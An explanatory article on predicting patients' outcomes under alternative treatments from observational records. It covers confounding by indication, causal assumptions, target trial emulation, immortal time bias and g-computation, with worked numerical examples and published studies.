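# Predicting how a patient would have responded to another treatment: confounding, bias and validation without randomised data

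## What these models predict and why patient records can mislead them

A counterfactual outcome predictor is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment strategy, including strategies the patient did not follow. Statisticians also call this task "causal prediction", "counterfactual prediction" or "prediction under interventions". Developers usually train the model on data from routine care, such as electronic health records and disease registries. An ordinary risk model estimates how patients of a certain kind fare under whatever care they happen to get. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024) point out in *Prediction Under Interventions* that its forecasts therefore blend people who followed the treatment of interest with people who did not. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs separate estimates of the patient's outcome with and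 without the treatment.

Researchers have proposed such models in several parts of medicine. In intensive care, they aim to predict whether a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would do better with more intravenous fluid or with drugs that raise blood pressure. In cancer, they hope to find the point at which further chemotherapy stops being worth its toxicity, though these studies often use simulated tumours, according to *A Review of Deep Learning for Individualized Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026). For transplantation, Keogh and Van Geloven used records of 43,190 people on the US liver waiting list to estimate each candidate's three-year risk of dying or leaving the list through worsening health; the mean was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. For chronic disease, Dennis, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A five-drug class model using routinely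 available clinical features to optimise prescribing*, used 100,107 drug initiations from English primary care to build a model that predicts blood glucose after a year on each of five classes of diabetes drug. The most ambitious proposals are for models that simulate a patient's whole future course under each treatment. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, call such a model a "world model", and others call it a "digital twin".

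### One patient, two treatments, one outcome

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes. Her HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the past few months, is too high at 65 mmol/mol. Her doctor is choosing between an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, and a sulfonylurea, which makes the pancreas release more insulin. She takes the SGLT2 inhibitor, and a year later her HbA1c is 55. On the sulfonylurea it might have been 52 or 61, but nobody can measure what it would have been. Switching her to the sulfonylurea for the following year would not show this either, because she would be older, her diabetes might have advanced, and a year on the first drug would have changed her starting point.

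Write Y(1) for the HbA1c she would have after a year on the SGLT2 inhibitor and Y(0) for the one she would have on the sulfonylurea. Statisticians call both of these potential outcomes, and the effect of choosing one drug over the other, for her, is Y(1) − Y(0). Let A be 1 if she took the SGLT2 inhibitor and 0 if she took the sulfonylurea. Her record then contains

Y = A × Y(1) + (1 − A) × Y(0),

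which comes to 55 and carries no trace of the other number. In the usual vocabulary, which *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) sets out, the outcome under the treatment she received is factual and the outcome under any alternative is counterfactual.

A model trained on other patients' records can estimate E[Y(a) | H = h], the average outcome that patients with recorded history h would have if all of them took treatment a. It cannot recover one patient's outcome under the treatment she did not receive. The difference between these averages for two treatments is the conditional average treatment effect. Many papers informally call it the individualised treatment effect, although strictly that name refers to one patient's own Y(1) − Y(0). *A Review of Deep Learning for Individualized Treatment Effect Estimation* also uses the name informally, but acknowledges that the quantity is an average.

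An average effect can hide harm to some patients. If 100 patients have identical records, and 30 would die without a drug and 20 with it, the drug lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. It might save 10 people and harm nobody, or it might save 25 and kill 15 who would otherwise have lived, with 5 dying either way. The death counts are the same in both cases, so neither the records nor an ordinary trial can tell them apart. If an unrecorded trait, such as a gene variant, distinguishes the 15, the model's advice is wrong for all of them. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, constructs a case of this kind, in which the effect on an individual need not have the same sign as the average for people with the same records. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual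 Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that a treatment can even have an average effect of zero in a population where it helps some people and harms others.

Recording more about each patient narrows the group over which the model averages. With a rich enough history, the average may come close to the patient's own effect, but nobody can tell from the data how close. A prediction of "20% risk with the drug" therefore means that about 20 in 100 patients with this recorded history would die if they all took it, and even that estimate has a margin of error. Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026), in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*, ran the five-drug model on a patient much like the woman above. It predicted the largest response for a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a drug class that imitates a gut hormone, but the confidence intervals for two other classes overlapped with this prediction. They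 suggest choosing according to the patient's preferences, for instance between tablets and injections.

### How a helpful drug comes to look harmful

Even the average effect of a treatment is hard to estimate, because doctors do not assign treatments at random. A confounder is a factor, such as severity of illness, that influences both the choice of treatment and the patient's outcome. When the illness that prompts a treatment also worsens the outcome, the treatment can look harmful even if it helps. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

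In a hypothetical example, a hospital sees 1,000 patients with a serious infection, 400 severely ill and 600 mildly ill. Doctors can give a new drug once, on admission, and mostly keep it for the severe cases.

| Severity on admission | Received the drug | Died within 30 days | No drug | Died within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 320 | 96 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Mild | 80 | 4 (5%) | 520 | 52 (10%) |
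| All patients | 400 | 100 (25%) | 600 | 84 (14%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, from 40% to 30% among the severely ill and from 10% to 5% among the mildly ill. Yet in the bottom row, which combines the groups, 25% of the patients who received the drug died, against 14% of the rest. The drug looks harmful there because four in five of those who received it were severely ill, compared with fewer than one in seven of those who did not.

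We can correct for this by comparing treated and untreated patients of the same severity, then weighting each severity group's death rates by its share of all patients. Severe cases make up 40% of all patients and mild cases 60%. If everyone had received the drug, the expected death rate would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. If nobody had, it would be 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%. The drug therefore lowers the expected death rate by 7 percentage points, although the unadjusted comparison made it appear to raise the rate by 11.

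A predictor can account for differences between patients only if its inputs record them. If severity is an input, the predictor can learn the 30% and 40% that apply to a severely ill patient. Without severity, it learns 25% and 14%, which wrongly favour withholding a drug that would have helped. A hundred times as many records would only make these misleading estimates more precise.

The same pattern appears in real data on digoxin, an old heart drug that clinicians learned to reserve for sicker patients. *Safety and efficacy of digoxin* (Ziff, Lane and colleagues, 2015) pooled the available studies and found that, in raw comparisons, people taking digoxin were 1.76 times as likely to die as people not taking it. Adjusting for recorded differences between the groups lowered the ratio to 1.61. The ratio was 1.18 in studies that paired users with non-users who had been about equally likely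 to get the drug, and 0.99 in randomised trials, meaning no effect on deaths.

That sequence slightly exaggerates the gap, because the trials enrolled only patients with heart failure while many of the observational studies did not. Among observational studies confined to heart failure or atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, the raw ratio was 1.33, which leaves a smaller gap. Later trials have not renewed the concern about digoxin. *Digoxin Revisited* (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled analysis of 9,013 trial patients on digoxin or its close relative digitoxin, in which the drugs reduced episodes of worsening heart failure but had no significant effect on mortality.

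The severity of this bias depends on the outcome. *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* argues that it is worst for the benefits a doctor intends, because prognosis guides the prescription, and largely absent for side effects that nobody could foresee, such as a rash in someone taking a penicillin-type antibiotic for the first time. The bias can also distort estimates of side effects that doctors do foresee. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that doctors favour for patients prone to stomach bleeding. Those patients bleed more often than others, so the bleeding can be wrongly attributed to the painkiller.

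### Three assumptions behind every such prediction

Comparing patients of equal severity worked in the invented hospital because three conditions held there. Every counterfactual outcome predictor that learns from records needs some version of these conditions.

Consistency means that a patient who followed a strategy has the outcome that strategy would have produced. It fails when one label covers several treatments. Suppose the records use "intravenous fluid" both for a litre given over half an hour and for a litre given overnight. The average outcome under "fluid" then reflects the hospital's mix of the two, and a doctor who orders the fast litre may get a different result. The assumption normally also requires that one patient's treatment does not change another's outcome. This is hard to satisfy in transplantation, since a liver that goes to one candidate is no longer available to the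 next. Analysts can compare variants of a treatment where the records distinguish them, but the main task is to define the treatment precisely from the start.

Positivity, or overlap, means that patients with any given history have some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. In the invented hospital, 80 severely ill patients went without the drug, and the 40% figure comes entirely from them. Feng and colleagues give the example of a protocol under which every patient with a creatinine level above 3.0, a sign of failing kidneys, receives dialysis. The records therefore contain no information about how such patients would fare without it. A neural network will still produce a prediction for them by extrapolating from patients with healthier kidneys.

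Analysts can check this assumption against data more directly than the others. They can count the patients in each group, or estimate every patient's probability of receiving each treatment and look for values close to 0 or 1. The check becomes harder as histories grow longer and more detailed. Ten successive yes-or-no treatment decisions allow 1,024 sequences, and most of them will have few patients or none.

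Sequential exchangeability means that, given the recorded history, each treatment decision is unrelated to what the patient's outcomes would be under each strategy. In other words, the record includes everything the doctor saw that bears on both the choice of treatment and the prognosis. For example, two 80-year-old men may have the same cancer and identical charts, but the oncologist notices that one of them can barely cross the room, withholds chemotherapy from him and writes nothing down. When he dies early, his death counts against going without chemotherapy, which makes chemotherapy look better than it is. Nobody can confirm from the records alone that such things did not happen, because the records would look the same either way.

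Schuttevaer, Alsma and colleagues (2019) seem to have run into this problem in *Appropriate empirical antibiotic therapy and mortality*. They studied whether 1,039 emergency patients with bacteria in the blood survived more often if their first antibiotic suited the bacterium. Before adjustment, mortality was higher with a suitable antibiotic (11.1% against 8.7%), as one would expect if doctors gave the sickest patients the broadest antibiotic cover. The researchers adjusted for age, vital signs, triage category and other marks of severity in four different ways, and still found no benefit. They then looked only at the 449 patients who had received exactly one antibiotic, among whom those with and without a suitable drug were closely alike. In this group, the odds of death with a suitable drug were between 0.31 and 0.40 times the odds without one.

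Illness severity not recorded in the charts is one plausible explanation. Another is that the restriction changed the comparison as well as the patients included, because it removed everyone who had received no antibiotic.

For a single decision, the three assumptions fit together in one line:

E[Y(a) | H = h] = E[Y(a) | A = a, H = h] = E[Y | A = a, H = h].

The first equality follows from exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same history, those who took treatment a do not differ in prognosis from the rest. The second follows from consistency, which lets us replace the potential outcome with the recorded one. Positivity ensures that the last expression refers to actual patients. The left side is the quantity a doctor wants, and the right side can be calculated from a database. When treatment continues over time, earlier doses alter the disease severity that guides later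 ones, so this equation no longer suffices.

### What randomisation achieves, and why modellers use records anyway

A randomised trial makes the treatment groups exchangeable by design. If a lottery assigned the drug to 500 of the 1,000 infected patients, each half would contain about 200 severe and 300 mild cases. About 75 patients would then die in the treated half and 110 in the other, or 15% and 22%, the same figures that the adjustment by severity produced. Randomisation works without a record of severity, and it also balances frailty, family wishes and every other unrecorded factor, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows.

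Each patient in a trial still receives only one treatment at a time, so trials too yield averages. A repeated crossover trial comes closest to measuring an individual's own effect. Each person takes at least one of the treatments twice, so that researchers can separate a lasting personal response from ordinary fluctuation. Mori and colleagues found that nobody had yet run one for glucose-lowering drugs. The design is impossible for an outcome such as death or a treatment such as a transplant.

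Researchers still train these models on patient records because trials have limits for this purpose. Keogh and Van Geloven name strict entry criteria, small samples and short follow-up. In the digoxin literature, the randomised comparisons covered 8,406 patients, while the unadjusted observational ones covered 331,935. A trial large enough to measure one average effect is often far too small to show how that effect varies with age, kidney function and a dozen other characteristics at once.

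Diabetes trials show how narrow trial populations can be. ADOPT, later reused to predict drug response, admitted only recently diagnosed people who had never taken medication for the disease, and it excluded people with heart failure. A model trained on ADOPT alone would have had no data on people with heart failure or previous diabetes treatment. Few trials have tested some of the comparisons doctors care about. *Phenotype-based targeted treatment of SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists* describes a model for choosing between those two drug classes. It reports that few trials had compared the classes directly, and that there was no known trial whose data could be obtained to test the model.

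## Stating the treatment decision the prediction is meant to inform

An ordinary risk model, trained on a mixture of treated and untreated patients, estimates Pr[Y = 1 | X], the risk of outcome Y for people with characteristics X. A treatment decision requires Pr[Y(1) = 1 | X] and Pr[Y(0) = 1 | X], the risks those people would have with and without treatment.

Developers usually deal with this mixture by entering treatment as a predictor, keeping only the patients on one option, or ignoring treatment. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (2025), van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues use real models to show that each approach has "causal blind spots" that can lead to a wrong decision.

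### How risk models mislead about treatment

The PREDICT model, which draws on the primary care records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders, estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. One of its inputs is whether the person takes medication to lower blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who takes such medication, smokes, and has a systolic blood pressure of 120 mmHg and a cholesterol ratio of 3.5, the estimated risk is 15%. If her doctor changes the medication entry to "no" and changes nothing else, the estimate drops to 11%.

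The difference between these numbers is more likely due to confounding by indication than to the drug. Many people on the drug had an earlier diagnosis of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model leaves out. Someone who read the numbers as her risks with and without the drug would see a reason to stop it. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that predictive models commonly give blood pressure drugs a coefficient with the wrong sign.

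Treatment or lifestyle entries can mislead for other reasons too. In several models built only on heart patients, obesity was associated with lower mortality, which a doctor might misread as a reason to recommend gaining weight. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so heart patients who are not obese are more likely to have another cause, perhaps genetic, that is more dangerous. In a study of 17 million British adults, smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so it attributed part of the harm of smoking to those diseases. The researchers had warned against a causal reading, but van Geloven and colleagues report that France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies.

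Training a model only on patients who received one option does not solve the problem. A version of PREDICT trained on people who take no blood pressure medication would again give the 75-year-old woman a risk of about 11%, because it would have learned from relatively healthy people. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, was built only on patients who had the operation. Some doctors suggested using it to decide whether to operate. But surgeons had already turned some patients away, perhaps for reasons the model does not include, so its estimate may be too low for similar patients. It also gives no estimate of how they would fare without surgery. All 58 studies in a review of prediction models for ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, likewise included only patients who received the treatment. The stated aim of 11 of them was to help doctors decide whether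 to start it.

If developers ignore treatment, the model predicts risk under whatever care the patients in the data received. In a well-known case, a model for pneumonia predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home. But the asthma patients had probably done well because hospitals treated them intensively, so sending them home could have killed some of them.

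QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to offer statins, has a less obvious version of this fault. The model does not account for statins that people started during the ten years of follow-up, a problem known as treatment drop-in. A person's score may therefore be low partly because similar people later took statins, and a doctor who withholds statins because of that score may be withholding the treatment that helped make it low.

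Methods that address these problems directly are fairly recent. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) searched the health literature up to the end of 2019 and found only 13 papers that met its criteria.

### Writing the estimand as a trial protocol

Developers can catch many of these errors by writing down the estimand before they choose a model. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Based Decision Making*, list what it must contain: the population, the moment at which doctors will use the model, the treatment options, the outcome and prediction horizon, and the predictors. For a strategy g and predictors V, the quantity to estimate is then

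Pr[Y(g) = 1 | V = v],

the risk of the outcome by the horizon if all patients with predictor values v followed strategy g.

A good way to fill in the details is to write the protocol of the target trial, the randomised trial that would answer the question. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* that this is more precise than PICO, the usual shorthand for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. Researchers using PICO often write just "semaglutide therapy", which leaves open when the dose should change and when the patient should stop taking the drug.

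*Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies* (Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2022) gives such a protocol for patients with HIV in the US Veterans Health Administration. The decision was when to start antiretroviral therapy, the drug combination that suppresses the virus. The protocol refers to the CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys.

| Item | What the developer must settle | The HIV study |
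|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Who faces the decision, with every option open to them | Aged 35 or over, CD4 count of 500 cells/µL or less, no history of AIDS, no earlier antiretroviral therapy, in regular care |
| Time zero | The moment of decision, when follow-up also starts | First month in which the patient meets all the criteria |
| Strategies | What starts, when, and what may change later | Start within 3 months; start within 3 months of an AIDS diagnosis or a CD4 count below 350; never start |
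| Assignment | What will stand in for randomisation | Adjustment for recorded confounders |
| Outcome and horizon | What happens, and by when | Death from any cause within 5 years |
| Causal contrast | The effect of being prescribed a strategy, or of following it | Risk if everyone followed the strategy |
| Predictors | What the doctor knows at time zero | Age, sex, CD4 count, viral load, hepatitis C, recent HIV diagnosis, earlier preventive treatment for infections |

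A protocol for measuring an average effect does not need predictors, so they are an addition here. The predictors need not include every confounder. In the previous section's invented hospital, developers could leave severity off the form that doctors fill in and still obtain the correct average risks of 15% with the drug and 22% without it, as long as the training data included severity so they could adjust for it.

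Strategies usually take the most work to define. Some are single acts, such as an operation. Others are fixed courses ("start now and continue for a year") or rules that depend on the patient's condition, like the CD4 threshold of 350. Hernán and colleagues imagine two people who stop taking semaglutide, a man because he dislikes his doctor and a woman because of serious side effects. If the strategy includes stopping for serious side effects, only the woman has followed it. A developer who discards everyone who stopped would be trying to estimate the results of taking semaglutide regardless of side effects, a strategy no sensible doctor would recommend.

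The protocol must also specify how to handle events that prevent the outcome from occurring. If the outcome is a heart attack and a patient dies of cancer first, one option is to record that no heart attack occurred. A treatment that caused fatal cancers could then seem to protect the heart. Predicting "heart attack or death" avoids this, but gives the doctor one number for two quite different events.

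Many treatment decisions come up more than once. Luijken and colleagues discuss high-risk pregnancies, in which doctors can choose a caesarean section before labour and, if they don't, reconsider it repeatedly during labour. A predicted risk "without a caesarean" could mean without one at any point, or without one until the next assessment. When doctors reassess every hour, the second may be more useful, because they are not committing to avoid a caesarean for the whole labour.

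The available records may not contain everything the protocol specifies. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, the reporting checklist by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, therefore pairs each component of the ideal trial with an account of how the researchers reproduced it from their data. This pairing is also useful at the design stage, because it shows where the records have forced a change in the question.

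### Patients who must survive to count as treated

In a trial, a patient becomes eligible, receives an assignment and starts follow-up at practically the same moment. When analysts use patient records instead, they choose these moments afterwards and can easily choose badly. The best-known result is immortal time bias, which arises when a patient has to survive for a while to count as treated.

Suppose 1,000 people are diagnosed with lung cancer, and 500 of them, chosen by lottery, are booked for surgery six months later. The surgery has no effect on survival, and 20% of those still alive die in every six-month period. Within a year, 36% of each group will have died.

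Suppose an analyst sees only who had surgery, and starts everyone's follow-up at diagnosis. Of the 500 people booked, 100 die while waiting and 400 have the operation. In the second half of the year, 80 of those 400 die.

| Group in the records | Patients | Deaths within a year of diagnosis | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had surgery | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Had no surgery | 600 | 280 | 47% |

The "no surgery" group contains the 500 people who were never booked, of whom 180 died, plus the 100 who died waiting. As a result, a useless operation appears to cut the risk of death by more than half. A model trained on these labels would make the same error for every newly diagnosed patient. Adjusting for confounders cannot help, because a lottery decided the bookings, so there is no confounding to remove.

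Measuring follow-up from surgery for patients who had it, and from diagnosis for everyone else, only partly fixes the problem. If the death rate stays the same, 36% of the surgical patients die within a year of their operation. But the other group still includes the 100 people who died waiting for surgery, so its risk remains 47%. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* calls this version excluded immortal time bias and notes that it is less well known.

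One valid fix is to enter a copy of each patient under every strategy that fits their data at time zero. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called clone-censor-weight. In the example, all 1,000 people enter both the "surgery at six months" group and the "no surgery" group, and the 200 early deaths count in both. At six months, each group loses the 400 survivors whose treatment no longer matches its strategy. The 400 who remain count double to stand in for those removed, so their 80 later deaths count as 160. Each group then has the correct risk of death, 36% (360 of 1,000).

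Doubling works here because the lottery gave every survivor the same chance of surgery. In practice, surgeons choose fitter patients, so the weights have to reflect each patient's recorded health, and the result depends on assuming sequential exchangeability.

These mistakes can cause large errors. Hansford and colleagues describe a study by Boyne and colleagues of chemotherapy length for colon cancer. Grouping patients by the duration they had completed made shorter treatment appear to more than triple the death rate (hazard ratio 3.33). With copying, censoring and weighting, the ratio was 0.96, the same as in a randomised trial, though the confidence interval was wide (0.43 to 2.14). Yaacoub and colleagues examined 200 observational studies of drugs and found that over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned starting times.

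A related mistake is to mix long-term users of a drug with people just starting it. People harmed early by the drug may have died or stopped taking it, so the long-term users are survivors. Mixing the two groups helped make hormone therapy look protective against heart disease in one large study of women. When other researchers compared women starting the therapy with women not starting it in the same data, they found an increased risk, as a later trial had. PREDICT's medication entry also combines new and established users, so even without confounding it would not fit the 75-year-old woman's decision about whether to stop a drug she already takes.

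Sometimes the records have no clear time zero. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* gives the example of older adults, whose doctors often postpone statins because of other drugs or illnesses. There may therefore be no single moment when those who start statins and those who do not are equally under consideration for treatment.

### When treatment patterns change: HIV in US veterans

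Dickerman and colleagues used their protocol to examine how an ordinary risk model is affected when doctors change how they treat patients. They had records of 6,707 veterans, 98% of them men, who became eligible between 2000 and 2012. Over five years, 994 died and 2,364 dropped out of regular monitoring.

The researchers first trained a conventional model, a form of logistic regression, to predict death within five years. In patients held back for testing, its predicted risks closely matched the observed risks. Its c-statistic was 0.71, meaning that in 71% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died.

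They then used the g-formula to simulate the next five years for the same 6,707 people under three strategies: everyone started therapy immediately, everyone waited until they developed AIDS or their CD4 count fell below 350, or nobody started. No doctor would choose the last strategy today, but it served as an extreme test.

The conventional model's predicted risks were too high under both strategies that provided treatment and too low when nobody was treated. A developer who checked only the c-statistic would have missed these errors, because the model still ranked patients about as well as before, with c-statistics between 0.70 and 0.73.

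New models, each trained on one simulated future, gave well-calibrated risks for their own strategy. For a patient of average age, CD4 count and viral load, without hepatitis C and diagnosed more than a year earlier, the published coefficients give a risk of death of about 18% under the conventional model. Under the new models, they give about 13% with immediate therapy, 14% with therapy at the threshold and 31% with none.

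The new models' good calibration is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same simulation produced their training and test data. As a partial check, Dickerman and colleagues simulated the care that patients had actually received, and the conventional model performed much as it had in the real records. This supports the simulation for the treatment patterns of the time, but not necessarily for what would happen if nobody received therapy. The forecasts also depend on the records containing every important confounder and on future drugs working like those in the data.

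### Three methods, different answers: PREDICT-CVD

*Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) used data on 453,451 people from New Zealand's PREDICT cohort to test how much the choice of method matters when estimating how five changes would alter their cardiovascular risk. It refitted the ordinary model and compared three ways of adding a treatment effect to it.

The simplest method was to change the inputs, for example from "smoker" to "ex-smoker". Another method estimated each effect from the cohort and multiplied the ordinary risk by it. The estimates used inverse probability weighting, which weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. A third method multiplied the ordinary risk by effects from published reviews. The table gives the risk ratios, where values below 1 mean that the change lowers risk.

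| Change | Altered inputs | Weighted cohort data | Published effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lower blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Start blood pressure medication | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Lower cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Start cholesterol medication | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

The methods give roughly similar results for smoking but differ on whether blood pressure medication helps. Among people with untreated high blood pressure, the median five-year risk was 3.9%. The estimated risk after starting medication was 3.9%, 4.5% or 2.9%, depending on the method. The result from altering the inputs also depends on an arbitrary choice. The ratio is 1.12 if the drug is assumed to lower systolic pressure to 130 mmHg, but 1.41 if the doctor changes only the medication entry.

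Lin and colleagues consider an increase in risk implausible and blame confounding that the weighting failed to remove. The weighted estimate is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.62 that includes the published 0.73. It used only the 110,250 people who had a follow-up visit within two years, 29% of whom had diabetes, compared with 5% of the others. The researchers used further weights to correct for this selection.

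Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the estimands. The weighted analysis classified people by their treatment at the follow-up visit, by which time some could have been taking the drug for many months. "Lowering blood pressure without drugs" covers strategies that may have different effects, such as diet and exercise, and the published figure for it came from people whose pressure fell on medication. All three methods also took the ordinary model's prediction as the risk without intervention, although some of the cohort started treatment during follow-up. The published effects are therefore an imperfect standard, but for blood pressure medication they are far more believable than the alternatives.

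Using a treatment effect from trials causes a different problem when the patient returns. Suppose a man has a systolic pressure of 140 mmHg, and the model includes the full benefit of a blood pressure drug as measured in trials. He starts the drug, and at his next visit his pressure is 130. If his doctor enters both the drug and the new reading, the model counts the benefit of lower pressure twice and underestimates his risk.

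Sperrin and colleagues showed this inconsistency in the records of 4 million people in the UK. Their remedy is to keep entering 140, the last reading before treatment, as an estimate of what his pressure would be without the drug. The predictions then agree from one visit to the next if his untreated pressure would have stayed the same, which becomes less likely as he ages.

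## Adjusting for confounders that earlier treatment has changed

When a patient starts a blood pressure drug and returns with a reading of 130 mmHg, that reading is partly a result of the drug. It also affects the next prescription, since the doctor may leave the dose alone at 130 but add a second drug at 150. Blood pressure is then both an effect of the first treatment decision and a confounder for the second. Epidemiologists call this treatment-confounder feedback.

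This problem occurs wherever doctors keep adjusting treatment as a patient's condition changes. In the early years of HIV treatment, a low CD4 count prompted doctors to start the drug zidovudine, which then raised the count. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives an example from rheumatoid arthritis. A patient's disability score helps predict both death and who will receive the drug methotrexate, and methotrexate lowers the score. In intensive care, the cycle can take only hours. Feng and colleagues describe how clinicians treating sepsis keep adjusting fluids and blood pressure drugs in response to measurements that those treatments have just changed.

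Ordinary adjustment fails when earlier treatment has changed a confounder, even if the records contain every confounder. Robins (1986) published a general solution in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* and applied it to workers exposed to a hazard over many years. Workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so those with the longest exposure are often the healthiest.

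### A drug that halves deaths but looks useless

Suppose 2,000 patients have the same chronic illness. At a first visit, 1,000 of them, chosen without regard to medical history, start a month's course of a drug. At a second visit, doctors record whether the illness has become severe, then decide who will take the drug for another month.

Severe illness develops in 30% of patients who take the first course and 60% of those who do not. Doctors give the second course to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. The risk of death in the second month is 40% for severe patients who take the second course and 50% for those who do not. For mild patients, the risk is 10% with the second course and 20% without it.

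| First course | Illness at second visit | Second course | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Severe | Yes | 240 | 96 |
| Yes | Severe | No | 60 | 30 |
| Yes | Mild | Yes | 140 | 14 |
| Yes | Mild | No | 560 | 112 |
| No | Severe | Yes | 480 | 192 |
| No | Severe | No | 120 | 60 |
| No | Mild | Yes | 80 | 8 |
| No | Mild | No | 320 | 64 |

A developer wants to predict, at the first visit, a patient's risk of death if they take both courses and if they take neither. The obvious approach is to compare patients who took both with patients who took neither. Of the 380 who took both, 110 (28.9%) died, and of the 440 who took neither, 124 (28.2%) died, so the drug appears to have no effect.

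Yet the drug helps in both months. The first course halves the chance of severe illness, from 60% to 30%, and the second lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points whether or not the patient is severely ill. This benefit doesn't show in the comparison because doctors mostly reserve the second course for severe cases. As a result, 63% of patients who took both courses were severely ill, compared with 27% of those who took neither.

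### Why holding severity fixed does not work

The usual way to adjust for a confounder is to compare patients who have the same value of it. Among severe patients, 40% of those treated twice died, against 50% of those never treated. Among mild patients, the figures were 10% and 20%. The drug now seems to lower the risk of death by 10 percentage points, and a regression that includes severity as an input would give the same estimate.

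Those 10 points are the benefit of the second course alone. The first course works by preventing severe illness, so comparing patients of equal severity removes its benefit from the result, but leaving severity out confounds the second treatment decision. Robins, Hernán and Brumback (2000) describe this problem in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* and propose using severity to calculate weights for the patients while keeping it out of the regression.

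Holding severity fixed can also make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of 32,000 people with HIV and a treatment that has no effect on their final health score. Those treated twice average 54.7 points and those never treated average 68, a difference due entirely to confounding. Among people with the same CD4 count, whether high or low, the difference is still 8 points.

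The treatment in this example raises CD4 counts, so someone whose count is low despite treatment probably has worse underlying immune damage than someone whose count is low without it. Comparing treated and untreated people with low counts therefore compares sicker people with healthier ones. Statisticians call this collider bias because the CD4 count is a collider, a variable that two others (here, treatment and immune damage) both influence. The correct methods give an average of 60 points under both strategies. They do not need a measurement of immune damage, because doctors in the example base the second treatment decision on the CD4 count alone.

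### G-computation

In g-computation, the analyst works out how ill patients would be at the second visit if everyone followed a given strategy, and then applies the risk of death for each level of severity.

If all the patients took the first course, 30% would become severe and 70% would stay mild. If they all then took the second, the risks of death would be 40% and 10%:

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 12% + 7% = 19%.

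If nobody took either course, 60% would become severe and 40% would stay mild, with risks of 50% and 20%:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 30% + 8% = 38%.

The drug therefore halves the risk of death. The hospital example in the first section also averaged over severity, but it used the same severity mix for both treatments, which was right because severity there came before treatment. Doing the same here would mean applying the overall mix, in which 45% of all 2,000 patients became severe, to both treatments. The risks of death would then be 23.5% and 33.5%, again a difference of only 10 points.

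The same calculation works for strategies that depend on the patient's condition. If everyone took the first course and only severe patients took the second, the risk would be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%.

For a longer series of decisions, numbered 0 to K, let Aₖ be the treatment at decision k and Lₖ the patient's recorded state just before it. Let h be the history known at time zero. The g-formula for a strategy that assigns treatments a₀, …, a_K is

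E[Y(a₀, …, a_K) | h] = Σ E[Y | h, l₁, …, l_K, a₀, …, a_K] × Π Pr[lₖ | h, l₁, …, lₖ₋₁, a₀, …, aₖ₋₁].

The sum covers every possible course of the illness, l₁ to l_K. The first term is the average outcome after a particular course, and the product, taken from k = 1 to K, is the probability of that course under the strategy. In the example, K is 1 and the two possible courses are severe and mild. The formula is valid only if consistency, positivity and sequential exchangeability hold at every decision.

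With dozens of measurements and many visits, the sum has too many terms to calculate directly. Analysts usually fit a model for each measurement that changes over time and another for the outcome. They then simulate patients visit by visit, drawing each new state from the models and assigning whatever treatment the strategy requires. The study of HIV in US veterans obtained its five-year risks this way.

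There is also a version that works backwards through a series of regressions. In the example, the analyst first estimates the risk of death for patients who took both courses, which is 40% if severe and 10% if mild. The next step is to assign those risks to all 1,000 patients who started the drug, including the 620 who did not continue. That gives 300 patients a risk of 40% and 700 a risk of 10%, and the average is 19%. In general, let Hₖ be everything recorded before decision k, including earlier treatments. Then

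Q_{K+1} = Y, and Qₖ = E[Qₖ₊₁ | Hₖ, Aₖ = aₖ] for k = K, K − 1, …, 0.

Each regression uses only patients who have followed the strategy through decision k, and Q₀ is the prediction at time zero.

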